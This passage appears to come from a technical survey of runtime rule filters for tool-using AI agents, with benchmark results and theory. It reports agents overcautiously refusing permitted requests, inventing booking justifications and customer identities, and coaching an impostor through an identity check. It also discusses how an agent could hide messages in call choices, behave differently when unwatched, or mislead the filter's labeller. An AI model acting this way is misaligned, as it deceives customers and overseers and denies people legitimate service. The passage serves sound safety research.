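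The verdicts on the two formulas determine the contract's status. It is *idle* if the assumption is permanently violated, because the agent then has no obligation under the contract. It is *fail* if the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not. Otherwise it is *active*. When the session ends, any current violation becomes permanent because no continuation remains.

Take the refund rules as the guarantee and "at most two checks fail" as the assumption:

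| Session so far | Assumption | Guarantee | Status | Status if the session ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | currently satisfied | currently violated | active | fail |
| Successful check, refund | currently satisfied | currently violated | active | fail |
| Successful check, refund, confirmation | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | active | active |
| Refund without a check | currently satisfied | permanently violated | fail | fail |
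| Three failed checks | permanently violated | currently violated | idle | idle |

ContrAgent blocks a call that would permanently violate a guarantee. It can also withhold a tool's result from the agent if the result would permanently violate an assumption. By then the tool has already run, and its effects remain.

Under this definition, *idle* takes precedence over *fail*, so later events in a recorded session can hide an earlier violation. Suppose an agent issues a refund without a check and then makes three checks that all fail. The session ends as *idle* instead of *fail*, even though the refund came first. A designer can prevent this by putting the ban on unverified refunds in a separate contract with no assumption.

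Checking contracts separately can also miss conflicts between them. Suppose one contract forbids refunds once the agent has opened a dispute with the bank, and another requires a refund at some point. The two are compatible, since the agent can refund first. If it opens the dispute first, it can still satisfy either contract alone, but no continuation satisfies both. ContrAgent tests its library for conflicts in advance, but it checks each contract independently at runtime, so it would let the agent open the dispute. Agent-C would block the call because its solver checks all the rules together.

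Before the session ends, ContrAgent sends the agent a message about each duty that is still open. If the agent ignores the message, the contract ends as *fail*. If a duty uses a "next" operator, ContrAgent rejects every action after the trigger except the required one, though the agent can still end the session without performing it.

### Safety and success on written procedures

SOPBench tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures in seven customer-service domains. Some of its tasks ask for things that the procedure permits and others for things that it forbids. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks that end without the forbidden action. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

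| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% makes ContrAgent's safety benefit look larger than it is, because the baseline agent wasn't given the rules. An agent with the procedure in its prompt reached 94%. ContrAgent's main advantage over prompting is a higher success rate, because the prompted agent refused many permitted requests, and did so more often as procedures got longer. When a task had ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them.

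ContrAgent's safety advantage over prompting is larger with weak models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate fell from 90% to 68%, since a filter can't make up for a model's poor ability at the task.

Despite the 98% figure, the contracts leave many failures uncovered. Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench sessions recorded from 23 models, and the contracts caught only about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential label raised this to 75.4%, so most of the misses came from rules that the library lacked. False alarms were rare, at under 1% of safe sessions for 19 of the 23 models and 4.5% at worst.

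### Replaying attacks and scoring finished sessions

AgentDojo is a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or other text that the agent's tools return. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from 22 models and checked each tool call before the point in the recording where it ran. Their contract blocks an action with outside effects, such as sending money or an email, if its target first appeared in a tool's output and isn't a legitimate target for the task.

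The contract reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless work. A second library reduced the share to 1.7%, but the researchers had derived its rules from the attacks they tested it on. The first library also took some of its legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real operator would not have.

A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a block, so it counts the attack as stopped even though a live agent might have tried again another way. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because they only distracted the agent or changed its written answer. The rest used tool-call arguments that were legitimate in themselves.

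On GPT-4o, the first library lowered the attack rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed only one fewer harmless task. A simpler defence, in which a language model removes tools that the task doesn't need, lowered the rate to 6.8% with the same number of harmless tasks completed. ContrAgent takes 0.16 milliseconds per call, compared with about half a second for the simpler defence.

The same contracts can score finished sessions. R-Judge is a set of 571 recorded sessions that people have marked as safe or unsafe. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe sessions, and 97% of the sessions it flagged were unsafe. *AgentLTL* (2026) likewise uses one LTLf-inspired language both to score traces and to check calls as they happen.

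τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, scores an agent by the final state of the database. Xiao and colleagues rescored 4,464 of its sessions with 37 policy rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and call order. They counted a task as reliable only if all four attempts reached the right result without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7, an early 2025 model, got the right result four times out of four on 60% of retail tasks, 36% of airline tasks and 25% of telecom tasks. When compliance also counted, its score in all three domains was zero.

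Most of this collapse comes from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of its passing sessions. Without that rule, its scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. Other models broke rules that matter more to a customer. In 46% of its passing telecom sessions, o4-mini broke a rule that requires the agent to look up the customer's data usage before acting. Requiring compliance reduced its telecom score from 26% to 12%.

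### A game built from the manual

MENTOR starts from a manual written for human staff, such as a company's rules for booking travel. Three language-model agents turn it into formal rules. One translates the manual, another writes test traces and judges them against the manual, and the third settles their disagreements. The process stops when the formal rules and the test judgements agree, or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues point out that agreement is only some evidence that the translation is right.

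LTLf formulas specify the order of calls, with a separate copy for each thing the calls concern, such as a route. Checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago therefore doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. A constraint solver checks limits on arguments, such as a rule that allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and economy is full.

MENTOR then builds a game from the formulas and marks the calls in each state of the game. A call is *unsafe* if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and *progressing* if it brings an open duty closer to completion. The agent may also make calls that are neither. In the refund game, after an unconfirmed refund, a confirmation is progressing, an order lookup is neither, and the special call *done*, which ends the episode, is unsafe.

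At runtime, MENTOR blocks unsafe calls and calls with forbidden arguments, and suggests a permitted call instead. The suggestion can matter as much as the block. When an unfiltered agent tried to book business class, it read in the booking tool's error message that an urgent reason was necessary, and often invented one. MENTOR blocks the first attempt and proposes the same flight in economy, so the agent never reads that message. If the agent invents a reason anyway, MENTOR blocks that call too, because it takes the reason only from the user's original request.

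If the agent makes a permitted call while a duty is open, the response includes a reminder and a suggested next step, which the agent can ignore. MENTOR blocks *done* while a duty is open, but in the main tests it did so only during the first 25 calls of a possible 40. After that, an agent could end the episode without confirming its refund. It could also use up all 40 calls on order lookups. The step-budget filter would have blocked the lookups once the agent needed all its remaining calls to complete its duties.

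Some duties are beyond any filter's control. MENTOR's example requires a successful booking, but an airline that rejects every attempt can prevent the agent from ever fulfilling this duty. Unless we assume that bookings eventually succeed, no strategy wins the game, and MENTOR can only keep steering the agent towards another attempt. MENTOR also doesn't check what the agent writes, so Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that involve talking to people, which rules out the customer-service agent of the running example.

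The main test used MANTRA, a benchmark from the same group, which includes adapted versions of the τ²-bench retail and airline tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times, and the table gives the share of tasks on which all five runs passed:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, no filter | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, no filter | Claude Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
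| Medical care in a video game | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Standard errors are five to eight points, so Haiku's gain in retail could be chance. In the airline tasks, the MENTOR filter made Haiku more consistent, raising the share of tasks it passed in all five runs from 55% to 64%, but Haiku passed 67% of single runs with or without it. Both models are small, so these results don't show what a frontier model would gain.

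The gains were larger on bank tasks from SOPBench, which Anand and colleagues call AgentOrca. MENTOR raised the all-five rate from 0% to 76% for the small model Llama 3.1 and from 82% to 90% for the stronger Qwen3.6.

MENTOR's rates are far below Agent-C's 100% because they reflect a harder test. To pass, a run must both complete the task and follow the manual, as judged by the benchmark's own evaluator. Agent-C's 80.5% for tasks completed within the policy is more comparable, although it comes from different tasks and is based on single runs.

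An outside evaluator can also pass runs that contain errors. Anand and colleagues tried SOP-Bench, a different benchmark with a similar name, and found that its scorer ignores the arguments of tool calls. Of the patient-intake runs by unfiltered Qwen3 that the scorer passed, 68% had registered a patient with details that didn't match the agent's own lookups. None of the passing runs with MENTOR's text feedback had this error.

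### Getting a block through to the model

A filter for a robot can replace an action. A language model generates its tool calls one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a filter can act on either the model's input text or its output tokens.

*Prompt-level* delivery works with any model. The filter waits for a complete call and, if the call breaks a rule, rejects it and returns a message with the reason and, ideally, an alternative. ContrAgent and one version of MENTOR work this way. When Agent-C runs on a commercial model, it discards the rejected call and prompts the model again.

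*Token-level* delivery needs access to the model's probabilities for the next token, which commercial providers don't fully expose. Agent-C uses this access to backtrack. The model writes the tool's name, then the arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, the model rewrites only that argument. If the solver rejects the finished call, generation restarts from the tool's name. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, backtracking and prompting again both reached 100% conformance, but backtracking used 40% fewer output tokens and raised the share of tasks completed from 36.5% to 42.1%.

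MENTOR's token-level version adapts the STAR method from actions to tokens. A token that can lead only to unsafe calls gets probability zero, and a token that continues a progressing call gets a boost. The boost initially adds 0.5 to the token's probability before rescaling, and it grows by 0.5 with each step at which the agent doesn't make the call. If the agent would start a confirmation with probability 5% and nothing is unsafe, the boost raises this to about 37% at the first step and about 53% at the next.

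Tool names often share their first tokens. If *book_flight* is unsafe and *book_train* is safe, MENTOR has to allow the shared beginning "book" and can block *book_flight* only where the names differ. It also restricts each argument separately, so the model can still combine two permitted values into a forbidden call. MENTOR therefore checks every finished call again before running it.

Which version works better depends on the model. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the all-five rates on MANTRA were:

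| Domain | Llama 3.1, prompt | Llama 3.1, token | Gemma 4, prompt | Gemma 4, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 21% | 38% | 77% | 57% |
| Medical care in a video game | 9% | 42% | 79% | 65% |
| Retail | 18% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Airline | 36% | 57% | 66% | 50% |

Llama 3.1 often failed to act on the messages. In one task, it had to check which foods were in stock before giving one to a patient. MENTOR blocked its attempt to give milk and named the missing check, but Llama repeated the blocked call and never made the check, so the patient got nothing. With the token-level version, Llama couldn't write the forbidden call. It checked the stock, found cheese and completed the task.

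### The language models inside the filter

MENTOR depends on two other language models, one that translates the manual in advance and one that labels text during the episode. Anand and colleagues varied each separately and measured the share of tasks on which all three runs passed.

The rate depends heavily on which model translates the manual into rules. On the operations tasks, a Qwen3 agent's rate was 64% with rules from Claude Opus 5 and 68% with rules from GPT-5.5, but only 34% with rules from either a Claude Sonnet model or Qwen3.8. In retail, the differences for the same agent were smaller, and the Sonnet model's rules did best, at 46%. Some manuals therefore need a strong translator, but no single model was best for all of them.

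The labeller turns the user's request into a structured event, such as a request for business class with no urgent reason, and assigns free-text tool results to fixed categories. In the medical game, a Qwen3 agent passed all three runs on 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and on 70% with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini. The rate was between 2% and 7% with five open-weight models not specially trained for labelling.

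This is much worse than having no filter. Without one, the same agent passed at least 33% of these tasks on a stricter test, which required success in all five runs. A labelling error can let violations through, but it can also make MENTOR block correct calls or enforce duties that don't exist.

A small labeller, with four billion parameters, raised the rate to 68% after training on GPT-4.1's labels from other domains. In retail, the choice of labeller made little difference, and the rate was between 35% and 44% for every model.

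### Comparison with simpler guards

Both Kamath and Anand and their colleagues compared their systems with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy. The results for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary τ-bench tasks show why conformance alone is a poor measure of a filter:

| Filter | Retail: conformed | Retail: completed within policy | Airline: conformed | Airline: completed within policy |
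|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

On retail tasks, DynaGuard doubled conformance but cut the number of tasks completed within the policy by more than half. With AgentSpec, the agent completed slightly more airline tasks within the policy than with Agent-C, even though it broke the policy in about a fifth of all airline tasks.

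In the travel tests by Anand and colleagues, the main problem with simpler guards was that agents stalled. AgentSpec blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. On another task, DynaGuard rejected 50 calls in a row for lacking user confirmation that the manual didn't require. A third guard, Progent, checks only the arguments of each call, so it couldn't make permission to install software depend on an earlier security scan. An agent may also respond to a block by finding another unsafe route, as in a τ-bench study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed.

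Guidance seems to matter less for stronger agents. On 43 operations tasks, MENTOR raised Qwen3's all-five rate from 28% to 58%, while with AgentSpec the rate was 26% or lower. The stronger Qwen3.6 reached 77% with AgentSpec and 70% with MENTOR, a difference within the margin of error. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Anand and colleagues tested Agent-C, so there is still no direct comparison of the three temporal systems.

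## What a rule-abiding episode does not show

If the formula expresses what the designer meant, every label is correct, and the filter works in every episode, then every trace satisfies the formula. We still don't know whether the agent did what the customer asked, what it wrote along the way, or why it followed the rules.

### Blocked calls and completed tasks

The refund formula requires a refund but doesn't specify which order to refund or how much, so an agent that refunds the wrong order satisfies it. A designer can rarely write the correct order and amount into the formula, because they depend on what each customer wants. τ-bench therefore scores completion separately, by comparing the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced.

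Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used this score to study how blocking affects completion. They call a success *safe* if the agent reached the right database without breaking a procedural rule. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, three times each in every set-up. In the simplest set-up, the model called tools directly. In the others, the same model also wrote a plan before each action and then acted as a *verifier*, approving or rejecting its own proposal. One version of the verifier had the policy rules in its prompt:

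| Model and tasks | No verifier: all successes | No verifier: safe successes | Verifier with policy: all successes | Verifier with policy: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant calls on retail tasks. But safe success was below 5% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, task type and set-up, and 5.3% in the twelfth.

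In the study's table, total success hardly changed when a verifier was added, and safe success was already close to zero without one. The table therefore doesn't support the title's suggestion that verification reduces success. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since the set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Much of that increase comes from using a language model to plan and verify, which an automaton would avoid.

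### Invented identities

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on retail tasks involved identifiers the agent had made up. In one episode without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted this as a valid identity. The agent then completed the task, and the benchmark counted the episode as a success. A search like this would also satisfy the refund rules, which don't specify whose identity the agent must check.

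An automated audit found invented or ungrounded identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. That is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1%, so the two figures probably count different things. The verifier was prompted to approve every identity lookup, so a lookup for a made-up name like John Doe would have passed. The audit may also have been too strict, because it counted any identifier that didn't come from the retrieved data. Read literally, that includes an order number the customer typed.

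Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier unless an earlier tool call returned it. The first lookup needs an exception, because no tool has returned anything yet. A designer could write the rule for that lookup as G(check → given), where *given* is true if the name and postcode in the call appear in the customer's messages. A program can test this by comparing strings. The test would reject John Doe, but it would still accept an impostor who types a real customer's details.

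### Recovery after a block

Sah and colleagues also measured how often an episode succeeded after an intervention. The rates range from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero on retail tasks, where that model's figure rests on just three safety rejections. These rates are less striking when compared with the models' usual performance. Across the set-ups with a verifier, 21.3% of episodes with no rejections or tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with only rejections. The rate fell to 7.7% for episodes with both rejections and tool errors, although harder tasks may simply produce more of both.

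Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. The John Doe episode doesn't support this, because the agent was getting around the customer's reluctance, not a block. Dantas and colleagues also suggest that a refused call puts a model in a situation it rarely met in training, where it makes more mistakes, which then compound. Nobody has tested this idea on tool-using agents. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax as "Very Low", their lowest grade, because it comes from a single unreplicated study.

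The finding may not extend to stronger agents or better filters. Both models were small, as was the model that played the customer. The verifier's feedback included a reason for each rejection but not necessarily a permitted next step. In one airline episode, the feedback did include a next step, offering to transfer the customer to a human, and the agent took it and passed. Allowing more turns did not make up for the lack of such guidance. In a separate test on retail tasks, doubling the limit from 15 to 30 turns raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and going up to 80 turns added nothing.

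Later systems did much better. With ContrAgent, agents completed permitted tasks almost as often as before. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which guides the agent through the whole workflow, reports an average gain of 20 percentage points in the share of tasks the agent passed on all four attempts.

Blocking can even raise completion without such guidance. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four simple checks to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to complete the task correctly. The checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% and GPT-5.2's from 61.2% to 71.6%. Similar checks didn't help on retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. Blocking a call doesn't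 ensure that the agent recovers, and on one airline task GPT-4o mini repeatedly ran into the same check and failed all five attempts.

### What the agent writes

In the running example, a reply to the customer counts as a call, but the trace doesn't include what the reply says. An agent could refund $50 and tell the customer to expect $500, or reveal another customer's address, without changing the trace.

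The agent's text can also change what the environment does next. Suppose an impostor fails the identity check, and the agent tells him which answers will pass. He passes on his second try, and the agent issues the refund and confirms it. This episode satisfies all the refund rules, even though the check no longer verified his identity. The filter's theorem still holds, because it covers every permitted sequence of results, including this one.

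Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) found in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* that an agent unable to satisfy all its constraints may invent excuses, such as a system fault, without making a forbidden move.

A designer can bring some of this text into the trace by adding propositions about it. ContrAgent, for example, has a proposition that is true when the model's output matches a given pattern. A rule could then require every dollar amount in a reply to match the refund. A pattern that looks for digits would miss "five hundred" written in words. A language model could catch this, but it would bring back the labelling errors discussed earlier. In either case, the filter must hold each message until it has a label, because a reply can't be withdrawn once sent. Xiao and colleagues recommend a separate content check for harms in free text.

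Tool calls can carry hidden content too. A refund call may have a notes field that the agent can fill with anything. Even without free text, the agent's choice among permitted calls can convey information. If the rules let it look up either of two orders at each of ten steps, it can send ten bits to anyone who reads the log. A filter that allows as many calls as possible also leaves the most room for hidden messages.

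### Why the agent followed the rules

Traces don't determine some properties of an agent, even if they include every message. Two policies are *trace-equivalent* if they produce the same traces with the same probabilities in every permitted environment.

**Claim.** If two policies are trace-equivalent, one guarantees an LTLf formula φ exactly when the other does.

To prove this, let V be the set of traces that violate φ. The definitions of the LTLf operators refer only to the propositions at each step, so whether a trace is in V doesn't depend on which policy produced it. In any environment, the probability that a policy violates φ is the sum of the probabilities of the traces in V. Each trace has the same probability under both policies, so the sums are equal. A policy guarantees φ if its sum is zero in every permitted environment, so either both policies guarantee φ or neither does.

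The proof uses nothing specific to LTLf, so a more expressive language for traces would not distinguish the two policies either. Even a rule that compares several episodes, such as "treat customers with the same record alike", cannot tell them apart, because they produce the same collection of traces.

For example, suppose policy A always checks identity before a refund, and policy B does too unless it concludes that nobody is reading the log. If B never reaches that conclusion in any permitted environment, the two policies are trace-equivalent and no formula can distinguish them. If B does reach it, it issues a refund without a check, which violates the ban. The trace therefore reveals a motive only when the motive changes the truth of a proposition. Similarly, a formula can require the amount in a reply to match the refund, but it can't require the agent to be honest in the sense of believing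 what it writes.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related result for two policies that agree on every history a finite test can reach but may differ elsewhere. The probability of each reachable history is the product of the probabilities of the tester's choices and the policy's choices. These probabilities are the same for both policies, so the test cannot distinguish them. Further tests could distinguish them by reaching histories on which they differ, whereas trace-equivalent policies would remain indistinguishable even if every possible trace were observed.

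Recording blocked proposals can help an observer tell apart policies that would otherwise leave the same trace. ContrAgent removes a rejected call from the monitored trace, and Reddy and colleagues removed blocked calls from the record before scoring it. An agent that proposed 30 unverified refunds and one that proposed none could therefore leave the same trace. If the designer adds a proposition for each kind of blocked proposal, their traces differ. This is useful evidence about the policy, but an observer still can't use the traces to tell apart two policies that make the same proposals for different reasons. That would require evidence from inside the model, and Santos-Grueiro notes that researchers have not yet established which internal features correspond to reliable good behaviour.

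### Does the motive matter?

A designer may reply that a worst-case filter works regardless of the agent's motives. The filter's theorem holds for every policy, so the designer doesn't have to find out whether A or B is running. This is compatible with Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which Santos-Grueiro says limits what we can infer from behaviour but not what we can enforce.

This reply is correct about the formula, but it requires the theorem's conditions to hold: the filter must observe every action, receive correct labels, have a sound model of the environment and be able to make overdue calls itself. The designer no longer relies on the agent's good intentions, so these conditions must hold even if the agent tries to break them.

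An average error rate for the labels is not enough, because the agent may write messages to mislead the labeller. Even an exact field in the identity service's response is safe only if the agent cannot write to it. The agent must also be unable to alter the filter or the record of events. Xiao and colleagues assume that the surrounding software reports events faithfully, and do not address how to defend that channel.

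Assumptions about the environment must hold no matter what the agent writes. The assumption that at most two checks fail may be true of ordinary customers, but an agent could make it false by telling a customer to enter the wrong answers three times. This is another reason to enforce the ban on unverified refunds separately from the assumption.

Finally, the designer must accept the worst episode the formula permits. Under the refund rules, an agent with enough steps may refund every order a verified customer has placed and send a single confirmation at the end. A well-meaning agent is unlikely to do this, but a designer who disregards motives has to plan for it, for instance by limiting the number and total value of refunds. Some harms are hard to rule out this way because no reliable proposition describes them. The filter lets through a misleading reply that contains no false figure, and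 the customer's protection then depends on how the policy itself behaves.

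## Training, verifying and testing an agent without a filter

Without a filter, whether an agent follows the rules depends entirely on its policy. A proof that the policy follows them would be as strong as the filter's theorem, but such proofs are so far feasible only for small networks. Agents of any size can be trained towards the formula and tested, but these methods give at best a probability that the policy follows the rules.

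### Rewarding acceptance

Ordinary reinforcement learning bases the reward for each step on the current state, the action and the next state. The refund rules don't fit this scheme, because a refund is right after a successful check and wrong before one, even if the customer's latest message is the same. The standard solution is to run the automaton alongside the environment, as with the Markov decision processes above, and let the learner see the pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. The combined process has the transition probabilities

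P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on that step's labels, and 0 otherwise.

If an episode gives a reward of 1 when it ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, the expected reward equals the probability that the trace satisfies the formula.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses this construction to let an outside authority impose LTLf rules on a learning agent through a "restraining bolt", named after a device that restricts droids in *Star Wars*. In one example, a party robot must serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and give no alcohol to minors. The bolt can detect people's ages, which the robot can't, but it passes on only the automaton's state and the rewards. The paper's theorem reduces learning under such rules to ordinary reinforcement learning on the pairs (s, q), but its proof assumes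 that the hidden facts at one step don't affect those at the next in any way the agent can't see. This assumption can fail, for example, if a refund agent has to try a second kind of identity check after the first kind fails, because the state "not verified" doesn't record which kind it has tried. A language model avoids this problem because it has the whole conversation as input.

A *reward machine* is an automaton that outputs rewards as it changes state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes these automata in detail. Most learning algorithms treat the reward function as a black box, but here the learner has access to the machine's structure. It can therefore reuse a single observed step many times by computing what the reward and the next automaton state would have been from every other automaton state.

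Suppose the refund agent earns a reward of 1 at every step that leaves the automaton in an accepting state. In an episode of ten calls, it can check, refund and confirm, look up orders until step 9, and then make an unconfirmed refund at step 10. This violates the formula but earns 7, almost as much as the 8 for a compliant episode. Giving the reward only at the end avoids this problem, and De Giacomo and colleagues make that possible with a special proposition that is true only when the episode is over.

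The same construction is still in use. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes it for LTLf, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a version for infinite traces. *Do It for HER* (2026) extends it to rules about data, such as amounts of money, and keeps the numbers outside the automaton, as ContrAgent does.

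A reward that arrives only at the end gives the learner little guidance, so many methods add bonuses for progress. *RLAF* (2025) uses one such method as a baseline. It gives a reward of −0.1 for each step, 10 for satisfying the formula, and γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) for moving from q to q′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is higher for states closer to acceptance. For the refund agent, Φ could be minus the distance to acceptance. With γ = 1, the progress bonus is then 3 for a successful first check, 0 for an order lookup, and 1 each for the refund and the confirmation.

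These bonuses can distort the goal because their total depends on how the episode ends. They add up to the starting distance minus the final one, which is 5 for a complete episode and 4 for one that ends with an unconfirmed refund. The designer can prevent the distortion by setting Φ to zero whenever an episode ends, whatever the automaton's state. Every episode then earns the same total bonus, so the bonuses speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

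### Which rules an agent can learn with a guarantee

Even with the right reward, the agent must learn from a limited number of steps in an unknown environment. A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. A formula is PAC-learnable if some algorithm achieves this in every environment, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

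Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula on infinite traces is PAC-learnable if and only if it is *finitary*. A formula is finitary if, for some horizon H, the first H steps of every trace determine whether the formula is true.

To see why other formulas fail, suppose the refund agent has two identity tools, A and B. In one world, each call to A verifies the customer with probability p, and each call to B permanently locks the account with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the other world, the two tools are swapped. The rule is F verified, with no deadline. An agent that always calls the verifying tool succeeds with probability 1, and one that always calls the locking tool never succeeds.

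Until the learner has seen a verification or a lock, it can only guess which world it is in. The chance of seeing neither in N calls is (1 − p)^N, and half of all guesses are wrong, so a failure rate of at most δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 230 calls if p is 0.01, but about 23,000 if p is 0.0001. The learner isn't given p, so no number of calls is always enough.

Limiting the agent to H calls per episode removes the difficulty, because even the right tool then verifies the customer with probability at most Hp. With H = 40 and ε = 0.01, the learner can ignore any p below 0.00025, since both tools are then within ε of the best possible result. For any larger p, the learner can tell the two worlds apart with the required confidence after about 9,200 calls. With a fixed limit of H steps, every LTLf rule is decided by step H and so becomes learnable in this sense.

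The theorem applies to prohibitions as well as duties. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently proved that no PAC algorithm covers all safety specifications. Prohibitions are the easy case for a filter, whose designer starts with a model of the environment, but the learner has no such model. The theorem is also about algorithms that must work for every environment and every labelling. A designer who knows that *refund* is true only when the agent calls the refund tool doesn't need the agent to discover this by trial and error.

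Learnable does not mean cheap. The bound that Yang and colleagues give for finitary formulas is, apart from constants and logarithms,

(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) log(1/δ),

where |S| counts the combined states of environment and automaton and |A| counts the actions. For the refund game, with seven states, four kinds of call, H = 6 and ε = 0.01, the bracket alone comes to about 86 million steps. This is an upper bound, and a learner would surely need far fewer steps in such a small game. But for a language model each conversation is a separate state, so |S| is astronomically large and the bound is of no practical use.

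Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as the key probability fell, as the theorem predicts.

The negative result doesn't cover restraining bolts or reward machines, because they maximize discounted rewards rather than the probability of satisfying a formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is learnable if, for every ε, there is a horizon after which nothing can change its value by more than ε. Discounted reward machines meet this condition. For example, with the discount factor of 0.999 from the restraining-bolt experiments, everything after about 4,600 steps makes up at most 1% of the largest possible total.

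Discounting has its own drawback, because it can favor a faster policy over a more reliable one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per call, a policy that satisfies the rules in three calls in 90% of episodes and fails in the rest scores about 0.66, while a policy that always satisfies them in six calls scores about 0.53. A designer whose episodes have a step limit doesn't need to discount, and can make the expected reward exactly equal to the probability of satisfaction. The choice is harder for infinite traces. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical, because they need too many samples and depend on settings that nobody knows how to choose.

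### What recent training methods achieve

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains robots on tasks that combine goals with prohibitions. The algorithm first derives the prohibitions from the automaton's transitions into states from which acceptance is impossible, and a list of subgoals for each automaton state from the remaining transitions. One neural network learns the value of each action, and a second predicts the lowest level of safety that the robot will reach from then on. The robot takes the most valuable action among those the second network predicts to be safe.

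The algorithm learns from failed attempts by relabelling the place the robot reached as the goal. Without relabelling, average success fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. Success on the tasks with prohibitions fell from 75.4% to 4.6% when the second network predicted a discounted sum of future violations instead of the lowest level of safety.

The main test covered three simulated robots and five tasks, with five training runs for each combination. Average success ranged from 60% to 100%. The older comparison methods never exceeded 15% on tasks with prohibitions, although one did about as well as the new method on tasks without them. A policy for a robot arm succeeded in all 16 simulated trials and then worked on a real arm in a storage cabinet. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy in the limit if the numbers of states and actions are finite, but this guarantee does not cover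 the policy that exists when training stops.

Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work with policies that are closer to language models. Their policies are transformers that generate an episode token by token after training on recorded episodes. During training, the method samples complete episodes from the model in a form that allows gradients to pass through, and runs them through a matrix version of the automaton. This gives an estimate P̂ of the probability that the model's episodes satisfy the formula. The training loss is

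L = α(−log P̂) + (1 − α)L_D,

where L_D is the usual loss for predicting the recorded data and α sets the weight of the rule.

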